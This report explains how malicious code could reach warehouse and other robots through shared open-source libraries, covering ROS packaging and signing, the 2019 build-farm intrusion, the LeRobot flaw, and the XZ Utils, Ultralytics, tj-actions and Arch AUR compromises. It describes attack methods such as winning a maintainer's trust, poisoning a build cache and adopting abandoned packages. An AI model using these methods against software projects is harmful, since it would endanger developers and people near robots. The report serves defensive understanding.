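# Supply-chain attacks through open-source robotics libraries

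## Robots built from shared open-source code

Robots from competing makers often run the same open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code that anyone can read, copy and call from their own programs for free. A supply-chain attack through such a library begins when someone plants malicious code in it. The code then reaches robots through ordinary installations and updates, because the robots' makers already trust the library. For example, a warehouse robot might weigh 600 kg with its load and travel at 2 m/s, somewhat faster than most people walk. When its software detects a person in a camera image of the aisle, it orders the wheels to slow. If planted code deleted the person from the list of detected objects, or raised the speed in the order to the wheels, the robot could drive on unless separate safety equipment stopped it. This could happen even if the warehouse bought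 the robot from a reputable company and that company downloaded the library from its official source.

### The software of one warehouse robot

This robot uses most of its important software to turn a camera image into movement. A camera driver collects the raw image and converts it to a standard format. An object detector, usually a neural network, marks the objects it recognises, such as pallets, forklifts and people. The planner combines those detections with a map and laser scanner readings to compute a path and a speed. Motor control converts the speed into a command for each wheel, many times a second. All four run on an operating system, most often Linux, which starts the programs and gives them access to memory, the network and the hardware.

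Many makers connect these parts with ROS, the Robot Operating System. ROS is a collection of robot software that runs on top of an ordinary operating system, and its current generation is ROS 2. Each running program in a ROS robot is a node, and nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. In the warehouse robot, the camera driver is a node that publishes pictures on one topic. The detector node subscribes to that topic and publishes a list of objects on a second. The planner node reads the list and publishes a speed on a third topic, named "cmd_vel" by convention, for "command velocity". The motor-control node acts on whatever arrives on that topic.

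A node needs only the name of a topic and the format of its messages, and nothing about the program at the other end. A maker can therefore replace one camera driver with another, or take a planner that strangers wrote for a different robot and have it working within days. But when the planner receives an empty list of people, nothing in the message shows whether the aisle is empty or the detector has gone wrong.

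Makers share more of this software with their competitors in some layers than in others. The table shows the usual pattern, though some companies write far more of their own code.

| Layer | Open-source code that many makers share | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Linux camera support; ROS drivers that camera manufacturers publish | Firmware inside the camera |
| Object detector | PyTorch (neural networks), OpenCV (image processing), published detector models | The maker's own training pictures and the model it trains on them |
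| Planner | Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2 | Traffic rules for the site; software that directs the whole fleet |
| Motor control | ros2_control, a common framework for passing commands to motors | Firmware in the motor drives |
| Operating system | Linux, commonly the Ubuntu version | The maker's settings and update service |
| Safety controller | Very little | Nearly everything |

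The safety controller, in the last row, is separate, certified electronics that can slow or stop a machine whatever its main software commands. How much physical harm a false command can do depends a good deal on how independent the controller is from the shared code above it.

Developers install this software as packages. A package is a library or program distributed under one name and version, with a list of its dependencies, the other packages it needs to work. The installer fetches those, then whatever they need in turn. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot writes a small package that sends the robot from shelf to shelf, and lists Nav2 as a dependency. Nav2 organises its tasks with a library called BehaviorTree.CPP, which in turn uses ZeroMQ, a messaging library for networked software of all kinds. Listing Nav2 therefore brings in code from three separate projects, and a full installation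 brings in code from many more in the same way.

When a node starts, the operating system loads the node's libraries into the same running program, so code in any of them can ordinarily do what the node can do, such as read its memory, open its files and publish on its topics. Malicious code in ZeroMQ would therefore run inside the robot's navigation software, although nobody at the robot company had chosen ZeroMQ or perhaps even noticed it was there.

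These chains begin with maintainers, the people who have the right to change and release a package. Some work for large companies, some are university researchers, and some are volunteers who look after a package alone. Before the code reaches a robot, servers known as a build farm turn it into installable packages. A signing key lets installers check where a package came from.

### Measures of reuse

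Open Robotics, the organisation that looks after ROS, publishes annual usage figures. Its *2025 ROS Metrics Report* gives 984 million package downloads for 2025, 85% more than the year before, even though a server migration lost most of the data for July. In October 2025, packages went to 1,315,867 different internet addresses, up from 843,959 a year earlier. Users could choose from 34,614 packages, and the organisation's private list of companies that work with ROS had grown by 26% to 1,579.

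None of these figures is a count of robots. One address may represent a university with hundreds of machines or a single student's laptop. Automated test servers also download the same packages repeatedly. Open Robotics, which does not track its users, offers the numbers as ballpark estimates and considers them a reasonable lower bound.

ROS 1, the previous generation, accounted for 11.6 million downloads in October 2025, or 8.8% of that month's total. The total was therefore about 132 million, or roughly 100 packages per address. Few developers choose that many packages by hand. Automated downloads presumably explain part of the number, and much of the rest is likely to be packages downloaded because other packages needed them.

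Use is also concentrated in a few ROS distributions, which are named sets of packages that the project releases and supports together for some years. Two of them, Humble and Jazzy, made up 73% of downloads. Robots on the same distribution tend to run the same libraries in the same or nearly the same versions, so a fix or a deliberately planted fault in one library can affect many robots. The ROS 1 downloads suggest another weakness, the continued use of unsupported software. They had fallen by only 5% in a year, to 11.6 million, although the last ROS 1 distribution went out of support in May 2025.

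Besides packages from the ROS project's own servers, developers download Docker images, which bundle a program with nearly everything it needs to run. With these, a complete ROS installation works at once on a new computer. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) collected usage figures for 4,429 ROS-related images, which had 74.7 million downloads in total. The main verified publishers, including the ROS project, accounted for 89.8% of these downloads. The remaining 7.6 million came from roughly 4,400 images by other publishers, an average of about 1,700 downloads per image.

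That 10% again refers to downloads, not users. The figures show how often people download third-party images, but Shen and colleagues stress that they do not imply the images are malicious. When someone installs packages one at a time, the installer can check where each came from, but someone who downloads a finished image relies on its publisher for everything in it, including anything the publisher added.

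The same crawl covered 5,322 repositories, or project folders, on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code. They belonged to 3,636 owners, and only 76 repositories had official status. More than 2,000 had fewer than five stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Stars are a poor measure of quality, but a project with three stars has probably had few readers who would notice a strange change.

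### Planted code and accidental flaws

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. If the attack uses a library, that library is tainted, meaning someone has deliberately put malicious code into it. Robots also contain plenty of code that is dangerous because a programmer made a mistake or left out a protection. The two are easy to confuse in news reports because both can let a stranger take control of a machine. A widely reported flaw of April 2026 shows the difference.

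Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models, publishes LeRobot, an open-source library for robots that learn their tasks from recorded examples. The library works with hardware from several makers, from hobbyists' arms to a Unitree humanoid. The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, was in a component for robots whose neural network is too slow to run on board. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes how the robot streams its latest observation to a server, which computes the next actions and sends them back while the robot carries out those already in its queue.

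LeRobot encoded this traffic with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Loading pickled data can run code hidden in it, so programs should load it only from trusted sources. LeRobot did not check who was sending the data, and it did not encrypt the connection. Anyone with network access to the server or to the computer that controlled the robot could run commands on that machine by sending it a specially made message, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News reported a warning from the security company Resecurity that such servers tend to run with broad privileges, so an intruder might steal passwords and models, move on to other computers or interfere with the connected robots.

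LeRobot was popular, with nearly 24,000 GitHub stars at the time, but that figure does not show how many robots ran the faulty component. Other companies had built on that component. Trossen Robotics, which makes robot arms, recommends it for slow models in a manual page titled *Async Inference*. According to the same page, LeRobot's basic installation leaves out the packages the component needs. The flaw therefore mattered only if a user added those packages, started the server and left it within an attacker's reach. The warehouse robot would be exposed only if its maker had, for example, given it an arm and run the arm's neural network in this way. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, told users that LeRobot had so far been mainly a research and prototyping tool, and that security in deployment had therefore not been a strong focus.

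Published records do not confirm that this severe flaw has been fixed. A researcher with the alias "chenpinji" reported it in December 2025, and the LeRobot team answered in January that this part of the code needed almost complete rewriting. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published the details in April, before a patch existed. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* gave version 0.6.0 as the planned fix. That version came out on 7 July 2026, but Hugging Face did not mention the flaw in its announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). Nine days later, the entry in a public database of open-source flaws, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and named no fixed one. The 0.5.1 limit dates from April, before 0.6.0 existed, so it does not show that 0.6.0 is safe. Given the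 plan, 0.6.0 may well contain the fix. In the same announcement, Hugging Face advised anyone who still needs an older Nvidia robot model to stay on 0.5.1, an affected version.

The flaw's entry in the international catalogue, MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 24 April 2026. CISA rated exploitation as "proof of concept", meaning that someone had demonstrated the attack but the agency had recorded no active use of it.

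There is no sign that anyone wrote the faulty code to harm users, so LeRobot was not a tainted library. The developers may still have been negligent. Lobstein pointed out that they had added comments to silence an automatic checker that flagged pickle, and that Hugging Face had itself created a safer format because of pickle's dangers. The developers set the warning aside in code they regarded as experimental. They gained no secret access through the flaw and hid nothing. The code was public, and two outsiders found the problem by looking at it.

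A flaw is harmless until somebody finds it and can reach the machine, so a firewall that blocks the server's network port would have protected most LeRobot users. Planted code needs no open port, because it runs whenever the robot's own software calls it, and it can wait for a particular date or place before acting. The standard advice for a flaw is to install the newest version quickly, but the newest version of a compromised library may be the one that contains the malicious code, so updating promptly can install it. Removing the library may not fix the problem, since the code may already have stolen passwords or installed something else.

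An attacker can plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, such as a missing check, and exploit it later. The code alone may not reveal whether the flaw was deliberate or accidental, so investigators have to look at who made the change, what else that person did and how they explained it. In LeRobot's case, the team openly admitted the problem and gave ordinary reasons for it, which points to an accident.

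### Whether it has happened

There is no widely reported case of a tainted ROS library harming a robot or a person. This is only weak evidence that no such harm has occurred, because it does not come from a systematic search of incident records.

Public catalogues of robot weaknesses would not necessarily include an incident in which planted code had moved a robot. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the group's first analysis covered 1,134 records, 255 of them specifically about robots. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, so the uncertainty over LeRobot is not unusual. The group judged that 81 of the robot weaknesses could have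 serious effects on physical safety, and it described this as its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

Such an incident might also go unrecognised. If the 600 kg robot struck a rack and its logs showed a wrong speed command, the technician would first suspect a bug or a failing sensor, and would nearly always be right. To discover planted code, someone would have to trace the command to the node that sent it, then through that node's libraries, most of which the robot's maker did not write.

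## How a package travels from its author to a robot

Most ROS libraries reach robot makers through a public release process that Open Robotics runs. Suppose a volunteer maintains the package that reads the warehouse robot's laser scanner and has just fixed a bug in the package. The table shows how the new version gets from the volunteer's source code to the robot.

| Step | Who can change the code | Who checks it | What a signature proves |
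|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Anyone with write access | Other maintainers, if there are any | No signature required |
| Public index | Nobody, since the entry only points to the code | Index reviewers, mainly for licence and name | No signature required |
| Release repository | The package's release team | No required review | No signature required |
| Build farm | The farm's administrators | Automatic jobs that test whether it compiles | Nothing yet; the farm's output gets a signature on publication |
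| Testing repository | The farm's administrators | Early users | The package came from a holder of the ROS signing key and has not changed since |
| Main repository | The farm's administrators | The release manager, mainly for broken packages | As in the testing repository |
| System image | The robot maker | The maker's own tests | If the maker signs it, that it came from the maker |
| Update to the robot | Whoever controls the maker's update service | The robot's installer, if it checks signatures | As for the system image |

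No signature in the last column proves that the code is harmless.

### From source code to package

The volunteer keeps the source code in a public repository, usually on GitHub. To offer the package through ROS, the volunteer first proposes an entry in the index, a public list of the packages in each ROS distribution. The entry gives the address of the source code and the branch, or line of development, to use. According to ROS's *Index Your Packages*, a reviewer looks at the proposal within a few days.

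ROS asks reviewers to check submissions against a published list of requirements. The source must be public, have a recognised open-source licence and a licence file, and contain properly described ROS packages whose names follow the project's rules. None of the requirements concerns what the code does. The mapping project lidar_slam_ros2 reports in its notes for its own releases, *rosdistro Binary Release (bloom)*, that review comments are usually about the licence, the maintainer's e-mail address and the quality of the description. A reviewer might still notice something suspicious, but the process does not rely on it.

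When a new version is ready, the volunteer runs a release tool called bloom, which copies the source into a second repository, the release repository, and proposes a new version number for the index. Each release repository belongs to a release team, which can be a single person, according to ROS's *Release Team / Repository*. The membership lists are public, so anyone can look up who can release a given package. In *Ros2-gbp release repository permissions are now managed via GitHub repository*, nuclearsandwich described filling most of the first teams with people who had already contributed to the teams' repositories.

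The build farm compiles the copy in the release repository. According to ROS, this is a common reason why a package builds on its author's computer but fails on the farm. It also means that someone who reads the project's ordinary GitHub page may not be reading the code that robots will run. A member of the release team, or someone who stole that member's access, could change only the release repository.

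A maintainer's write access to GitHub may sit in a file on their laptop. ROS's *First Time Release*, the current instructions for new packages, tells maintainers to create a GitHub access token, which replaces a password, set it never to expire, and save it in a settings file. They then don't have to type a password many times during a release. But anyone who copied the file could write to the maintainer's public repositories until the maintainer noticed and cancelled the token.

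An index maintainer usually accepts a new version within one or two days. The build farm detects the new version number and starts building without further approval. It prepares a source package, then compiles it for each supported platform against a minimal ROS installation to check that the author has declared every dependency. Ragnarök (2024), in *Open Robotics Infrastructure*, reported 11,339 of these compilations in ten days on the ROS 2 farm, or more than 1,100 a day. Many were presumably rebuilds after a dependency changed. Even so, no team of that size could read everything the farm compiles, and malicious code that compiles correctly passes the farm's checks.

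### What the signature covers

Ubuntu and Debian computers install ROS packages with a program called APT. For every package, the server publishes a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. The server collects these checksums in a list and puts the list's checksum in a second file, which is signed with the ROS key. APT can therefore verify any package in the repository by checking that one signature and recomputing the checksums.

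If everything matches when the robot maker downloads the laser driver, the maker knows that the list came from someone who held the ROS signing key and, under APT's guarantee, that nobody without that key has altered the package since. This protection is important because the main ROS package server does not offer encrypted connections, as a member of the infrastructure team confirmed in 2025 in the discussion under the *ROS signing key migration guide*. Without the signature, anyone able to interfere with the connection could swap the driver for another file.

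The signature doesn't protect against malicious code added before signing. If a thief used the volunteer's token to release a malicious driver, the build farm would compile and sign it as usual, and APT would install it without a warning. Debian's *apt-secure* states that trusting an archive means trusting the people who run it, which is different from believing that its packages contain nothing malicious.

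The ROS signature does not identify the volunteer who maintains the package. ROS relies on the maintainer's GitHub account for that. In Debian's archive, developers sign their uploads with personal keys, and the archive removes each signature after checking it. The ROS signature also doesn't show which source code produced the package, which provenance records are meant to do.

### From the testing repository to the warehouse

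Packages normally appear in a public testing repository 24 to 48 hours after the index accepts them. They stay there until the distribution's release manager manually copies the whole collection to the main repository, which happens every two to four weeks. This delay sometimes confuses newcomers. The index accepted FusionCore on 31 March 2026 and the farm built all four of its packages, but its author could not install them and asked why. Another user replied in *Ros-jazzy-fusioncore-ros not available via apt despite build farm showing SYNC* (2026) that the author only had to wait for the next monthly copy.

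The wait gives early users a chance to find faults while they are easy to undo. An older announcement, *Request for Kinetic Sync*, explains that the team can roll a package back during testing, but that once the package moves to the main repository, only a release with a higher version number can replace it. Any robot that has already installed the bad version keeps it until its next update.

But the wait is not a security review. In August 2026, 247 packages were waiting to be released for Lyrical, the newest ROS 2 distribution, and there were 48 regressions, meaning packages that had worked before and no longer did. *Preparing for Lyrical Sync 2026-08-19* (2026) asked maintainers to report any problems before the release. The wait can also shrink without warning. audrow (2025) announced on a Friday that 204 Humble packages would move to the main repository the following Monday, then wrote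 23 minutes later that they were already out. This was reasonable, since there were no known regressions. But a tainted package released at the right moment could reach the main repository within days, and anyone using the testing repository would be exposed even earlier.

The next steps depend on the robot maker. A careful maker installs chosen versions into a system image, a complete copy of the robot's software, and tries it on a few machines before sending it to the rest through its own update service. If the maker signs the image, the robot checks only that signature, not the one from ROS. The maker's tests would probably catch a laser driver that failed to report obstacles but miss one that worked normally until a certain date.

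Other machines fetch packages from the ROS servers directly. In the discussion under the 2025 guide, one user mentioned production machines with their own APT settings for the ROS repository. Machines set up this way get fixes sooner, but they would also get a tainted version sooner.

### Routes that skip the build farm

A lot of robot software never passes through these steps. Much of it is Python code from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. ROS keeps a database that translates the names of dependencies into packages for each operating system, and it accepts PyPI packages there if no system package exists. Two people must review each new entry, but a typical entry gives only the package's name, so the installer normally fetches the newest version. The package's author can therefore change the code after the review without any check by ROS.

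ROS limits this risk for its own packages. Packages compiled on the build farm must take their dependencies from system packages, so they cannot bring a PyPI dependency into the main repository. The rule does not cover software that robot makers assemble themselves, and many AI libraries used in robots, including LeRobot, come from PyPI.

For a ready-made container image, such as the Docker images described earlier, any signature check by APT happened on the publisher's computer during the build.

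Developers also compile code straight from the source repository, often because they want a feature that has not reached the main repository yet. They get whatever the branch currently contains, with no index review, ROS signature or time in testing. However, they don't depend on the build farm, and they can read the source they compile. The ROS project suggests this route, or a separate Ubuntu archive, for packages that need newer versions of system libraries and might interfere with other software.

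### The break-in of 2019

All packages on the main route depend on the build farm, and in 2019 an intruder got into it. In late May, Open Robotics took offline the machine that ran the ROS 1 farm. The intruder had gained enough rights on that machine to read the private signing key and place packages in the public repository, according to gerkey's *Security issue on ROS build farm*. With both, the intruder could have published a tainted package that every user's installer would have accepted as genuine.

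The farm built other developers' software using Jenkins, a widely used open-source program that starts and supervises automatic jobs. Open Robotics believed that the intruder got in through an accidental flaw in the Groovy Plugin, an add-on that lets Jenkins run scripts in the Groovy language, and urged other Jenkins users to install the fix.

Open Robotics brought in independent security experts, who found no sign of anything beyond a routine attack by a group that wanted to use the machine's processors. Intruders commonly do this to mine cryptocurrency. But gerkey wrote that the team could probably never completely rule out tampering with the packages.

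The intruder's level of access explains the caution. The intruder could have stolen the signing key without leaving a trace, because copying a key does not alter it and someone who controls a machine can often edit its logs. A package that the intruder altered and signed with the real key would have passed the same checks as an unaltered one. The team could have recompiled the source and compared the results with the published files, but ordinary compilation often produces slightly different files each time (reproducible builds, covered later, avoid this). The intruder's likely motive makes tampering improbable, but the evidence can't rule it out.

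The team therefore rebuilt every package on a newly installed build farm for the supported distributions, Kinetic, Lunar and Melodic, and for Indigo, whose support had just ended. It rebuilt each package's dependencies first, so that no new package depended on an old one. Staff from Amazon's cloud business helped with the diagnosis and tested the results. On 7 June, about a week and a half after the work began, tfoote (2019) announced that the rebuilt packages and a new key were in place.

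The team moved packages for still older distributions to a separate archive, snapshots.ros.org, without rebuilding them. It re-signed the archive's package lists with a key unique to that server and told users to judge the risk for themselves. The new signature shows that nobody has changed those packages since the move, but it would also cover any package the intruder had altered in May.

ROS 2 had its own build farm but shared the key that may have been stolen. The team believed the ROS 2 repositories were intact, so it changed their key and left the packages as they were, as the notice *Key rotation for ROS 2 apt repositories* records.

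Every user then had to install the new key and remove the old one. A machine without the new key could not get updates, so its owner would soon notice. Leaving the old key in place had no visible effect, but the machine would still accept packages signed by anyone who had copied that key. An attacker would also have needed a way to deliver such a package, for instance by tampering with the unencrypted connection. Since Open Robotics does not track its users, nobody knows how many machines kept the old key. Companies also had to find the old key in their container recipes and automated test settings, where people tend to enter keys once and forget them.

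Before the break-in, the farm itself imported its basic tools from an unsigned repository, under a default setting named "blindtrust". The team afterwards signed that repository and changed the default for new farms, as *ROS bootstrap repository is now signed* explains. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which promotes open-source software for data centres, has since listed the case in a catalogue of supply-chain compromises. Its entry, *Security issue on ROS build farm*, repeats that tampering can never be fully excluded but offers no new evidence that it took place.

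### Replacing a key on machines in use

In a forum *Digest* (2016) from May 2016, Open Robotics announced that its signing key was becoming obsolete as encryption improved and that it planned to generate a modern one. The old key was apparently still in use three years later, when the break-in forced a change.

The replacement key caused another problem because the team, in a hurry in 2019, had published it with a default lifetime of two years. People on the team noticed the expiry date and agreed to review how they handled keys, but Scott and nuclearsandwich (2021) admit in *Post-mortem* that the review never took place. (They mistakenly date the break-in to 2018, but the key was created on 30 May 2019.) The key expired at midnight UTC on 29 May 2021, which was Friday evening in the United States, at the start of a holiday weekend.

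Robots already at work kept running, because an expired signing key does not affect installed software. New installations, updates, and automated test systems at companies and universities failed. The secret half of the key was safe, so the team only had to publish the public half again with a later expiry date, 1 June 2025. But every computer still held a copy with the old date, which its owner had to replace by hand. In the replies to the notice, *ROS GPG Key Expiration Incident*, some users reported that the recommended command did nothing, because earlier installation instructions had put the key in a different place.

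Scott and nuclearsandwich proposed a better system, in which ordinary package updates would deliver future keys. A physically protected root key would authorise several lesser keys, each easy to replace and used for only one service. Progress was slow, and in late 2023 the key of the snapshots archive expired as well. In *Again... Snapshot repo GPG key expired*, a member of the infrastructure team explained that almost any change to a key meant manual work on every configured system in the community. The team had therefore held out for one perfect migration, to the point of paralysis, and had found its plan for hardware-protected keys incomplete when it tried to implement them.

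The main key was due to expire again on 1 June 2025. Six days earlier, claraberendsen (2025), in *ROS Signing key expiracy*, announced a guide to a new package that contains the key and the repository settings. Once a computer has this package, it can get the next key through a routine update. A user in the same thread had described the package as holding the key with a new expiry date, so the 2025 change seems to have kept the secret key created in 2019, while extending the key's life and changing how it is delivered.

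Even this change caused problems. One engineer ran the first command without sufficient permissions, so the new package did not install. The engineer then followed the instructions to delete the old settings, which left the system unable to fetch ROS packages. Official container images still carried the expired key until their publishers rebuilt them. The snapshots key expired at about the same time, and in a comment under the *ROS signing key migration guide*, one company reported that many of its automated builds had been failing for nearly a week. These users all had engineers available and were reading the forum, but the operators of a warehouse robot may not have an engineer or follow the forum. If the robot is switched off or offline during the changeover, someone has to repair its settings later.

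Today a project committee, which had seven members in October 2024, looks after the build farm. The farm still runs on Jenkins, and the team scheduled a Jenkins upgrade for August 2026 (Cristóbal, 2026). Open Robotics asked users to help pay for the farm in December 2025. The committee intends to change signing keys more often now that it can deliver new keys through updates.

That method works best for a planned change, because the package containing the new key must be signed with the old key, which the computer already trusts. If someone had stolen the old key, as may have happened in 2019, they could sign a similar package containing their own key. Owners would then need to get the genuine key some other way, and would probably have to change machines by hand again.

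## How malicious code gets into a trusted library

A signing key protects a package only after someone has built it, so attackers usually try to insert malicious code before or during the build. They can win over a library's maintainer, tamper with the machines that build it, take over an abandoned package, or publish a new one. Most well-documented cases involve software outside robotics, but robots run much of the same code, and their developers use the same tools.

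### A patient helper: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin, a volunteer in Finland, did most of the work on the project for years. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and useful ones followed. The next spring, accounts with almost no other history online began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was an unpaid hobby project. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him and might get a bigger role.

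The programmer Russ Cox, who published a timeline of the attack in April 2024, thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. By early 2023 Tan could change the code directly, and published a release that March. Almost a year of ordinary maintenance followed before the attack.

In February 2024 Tan added the malicious code to the public source repository, hidden in two files that looked like samples for testing decompression. Tan put the step that unpacked and activated it only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download and compile. Someone reading the repository would have seen two odd test files and nothing that used them. In ROS, a project's release repository can similarly differ from its GitHub page.

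The target was the SSH server, the program administrators use to log in to a machine remotely. SSH does not need liblzma, but several distributions had modified their SSH servers in a way that loaded it indirectly. On those systems, anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands without an account.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the code by accident. While measuring small differences in speed on a Debian test system, he noticed that SSH logins used a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second too long. He remembered puzzling error messages from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to liblzma, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first tainted release. By then the code had reached test versions of several distributions but no stable version of Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat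 Enterprise Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Most accounts of this attack don't mention how close it came to robots. Ubuntu 24.04 was due that April. Canonical, the company behind it, discarded and rebuilt every package it had compiled for that version since the malicious code appeared, and delayed the test release by a week. ROS 2 Jazzy, one of the two most downloaded ROS distributions, came out in May for the same version of Ubuntu. If Freund had ignored the half-second delay, many new robots might have shipped with the back door. But it worked only on Intel and AMD processors, so robots with ARM boards would not have been affected.

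The method suits any project with one tired maintainer, and many robotics projects fit that description. But an attacker willing to spend more than two years on an attack would probably choose a library like liblzma, which gives access to both servers and robots, over one that only robots use.

### A hijacked build: Ultralytics

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for YOLO, a family of neural networks that detect objects in images. The warehouse robot's object detector could easily be a YOLO model. In December 2024, an attacker got malicious code into two official releases of the library without gaining anyone's trust and, at first, without stealing a maintainer's password.

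Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation analysed the attack that month for PyPI. Ultralytics built its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs on GitHub's servers whenever code changes. Outsiders can propose changes to any public project, and one of Ultralytics' jobs processed these proposals with more permissions than untrusted text should get. The attacker used a proposal to make that job run commands that tampered with a cache, a store of files that jobs keep to save time. The job that builds official releases later used the cache and built the attacker's code into the package.

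The source on GitHub therefore stayed clean, but version 8.3.41, published on 4 December, ran XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency for someone else. A user noticed that the package differed from the source. The maintainers removed it after about 12 hours and released 8.3.42 as a replacement, but they had not yet found the cause, and the same build process put the miner into that version too. It stayed up for about an hour. *Popular Python AI library compromised to deliver malware*, a short report by Digital Watch, notes that version 8.3.43 was clean and mentions signs of further suspicious versions. The attacker did publish two more on 7 December, this time directly to PyPI with an old access token that the project had not cancelled.

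The Ultralytics attacker only had to send input that the build system accepted from anyone, whereas the intruder on the ROS build farm in 2019 had broken into the server itself. The payload was likely to be discovered because a cryptocurrency miner keeps the processor busy and the fan running. A less noticeable payload could have stayed in the package much longer than 12 hours.

Ultralytics publishes a guide to using its library with ROS, and volunteers maintain ROS packages built around it, but a robot maker still has to install the library itself from PyPI. A maker that installed it on the night of 4 December, with settings that selected the newest version, would have received the miner. The same weakness could exist in any robotics project that publishes to PyPI from an automatic job. Small ROS packages are less exposed because their maintainers usually start a release by hand and leave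 the compiling to the build farm.

### A tool that many builds share: tj-actions

GitHub Actions lets projects reuse each other's build steps. The step tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change touches, so that a project can run only the tests it needs. More than 23,000 repositories used it. In March 2025 an attacker gained control of it and redirected its existing version labels to malicious code. Projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version also got the malicious code, because a label on GitHub can be moved after publication.

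The code copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub tokens, tokens for publishing JavaScript packages, and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. According to the same alert, the attacker may have got in through another shared step, reviewdog/action-setup, which was malicious for less than two hours on 11 March. The security company Endor Labs later counted 218 repositories that had printed secrets, a small fraction of all users, because most had not run tj-actions/changed-files while it was malicious.

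Two projects important to robotics had to respond. Open Robotics used the step in rosidl, the ROS 2 code that turns message definitions into program code. In *Notice*, a member of its infrastructure team warned the community on the Friday night the news broke. When someone pointed out that rosidl still seemed to use the step, the team member replied that they had already disabled GitHub Actions on that repository until the core team could rewrite the job. The repository held no secrets that could leak.

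The other project was Eclipse iceoryx, a library that moves large messages, such as camera images, between programs on one computer without copying them. Some ROS 2 systems use it. Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse iceoryx] Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* identifies one job that used the step and 16 runs of it between 10 and 13 March. The foundation's security team found no potential leaks but asked the developers to check again in case it had missed any.

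The dates support the team's conclusion. CISA told projects to examine everything from 12 March to midday on 15 March, which covers eight of the 16 runs. But StepSecurity, which discovered the compromise, said it began at about 16:00 UTC on 14 March, more than a day after the last run on the list.

Neither project is known to have lost anything, but both had let a stranger's code run in their build process for a task that an Open Robotics engineer thought a few lines of script could handle. Robotics projects use shared build steps as freely as other projects do. The harm depends on what the build job can access. A job that only runs tests may hold no secrets, but one that publishes packages needs a secret that an attacker could use to publish under the project's name.

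### Abandoned packages: the Arch User Repository

Arch Linux, a distribution popular with developers, has official packages and a separate Arch User Repository (AUR), to which any user can contribute. An AUR package is mainly a recipe for downloading and building a program. Until the summer of 2026, if a maintainer gave up a package, another user could adopt it along with its name and history.

From 9 June 2026 attackers adopted abandoned packages in bulk. They changed the install recipes but not the programs themselves, so that installing a program also fetched a malicious package from npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. Sonatype's *Atomic Arch* (2026), which named the campaign, calls this inherited trust because the attackers took over projects that users already relied on. They also forged the author's name on some changes. According to The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over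 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers’ secrets*, these changes seemed to come from a long-standing maintainer whose account nobody had broken into. Coughlan (2026), in *Atomic Arch*, notes that the attackers numbered the first version of their new npm package 1.4.2, which made it look established.

The malware collected browser sessions and SSH keys, along with passwords and tokens for GitHub, npm and other developer services. If it ran with administrator rights, it could also hide its files and processes from the usual system tools. In that case the owner had to reinstall the system, because removing the package was not enough.

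Users reported the first malicious AUR updates on 11 June. In the forum thread *multiple malicious AUR updates* (2026), an administrator linked to a script that searched for the command these updates used. The attackers responded by switching to a different installer, then broke its name into pieces so that a simple search would miss it. It's FOSS reported that one volunteer, Nicolas Boichat, found a more heavily disguised batch with a small AI model running on his own computer. Arch stopped accepting new accounts on 15 June. In *Active AUR malicious packages incident*, Arch Linux urged users to read every change to a recipe before installing it. This was already the rule for the AUR, whose contents Arch has never promised to vet.

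Published counts of the affected packages range from about 400 to nearly 2,000, mostly because reporters looked at the same growing list on different days. SafeDep's *atomic arch* traces the list's growth from 408 packages in the first reports to about 588 in an early community list, and then to 1,937. A count of about 1,500 dates from 12 June, when Arch believed it had deleted every malicious change it knew of. FOSS Force (2026) reported that count and an Arch packager's warning that the published list was incomplete. Two days later, GamingOnLinux's *The security situation with the Arch Linux AUR got a lot worse* (2026) put the list at nearly 2,000.

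The best available figure is therefore about 1,900 package names, but not all of them were abandoned packages that somebody adopted. Coughlan examined 52 that Arch deleted outright and judged that the attackers had invented many of them. Twelve imitated the name of Exodus, a cryptocurrency wallet. Two others had names beginning with "test-malicious" and may have been tests by the defenders. Users could not easily check the list because, as one complained in the forum thread, the cleanup had rewritten the packages' histories. None of the figures measures how many computers ran the malware.

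The malicious adoptions started again about six weeks later, and Arch disabled adoption, according to FOSS Force. The Next Web estimated that roughly 13,000 abandoned packages had remained in the AUR after the first cleanup.

Few robots run Arch, and ROS mainly supports Ubuntu, so this campaign threatened robot developers' laptops more than robots. A GitHub token stolen from such a laptop might still give an attacker access to a robotics package. Taking over an abandoned ROS package requires more contact with people than adopting one in the AUR did, because a newcomer has to join the package's release team. That would slow down someone trying to seize hundreds of packages in a week, but someone who wanted only one could offer to help.

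### A new package for robots

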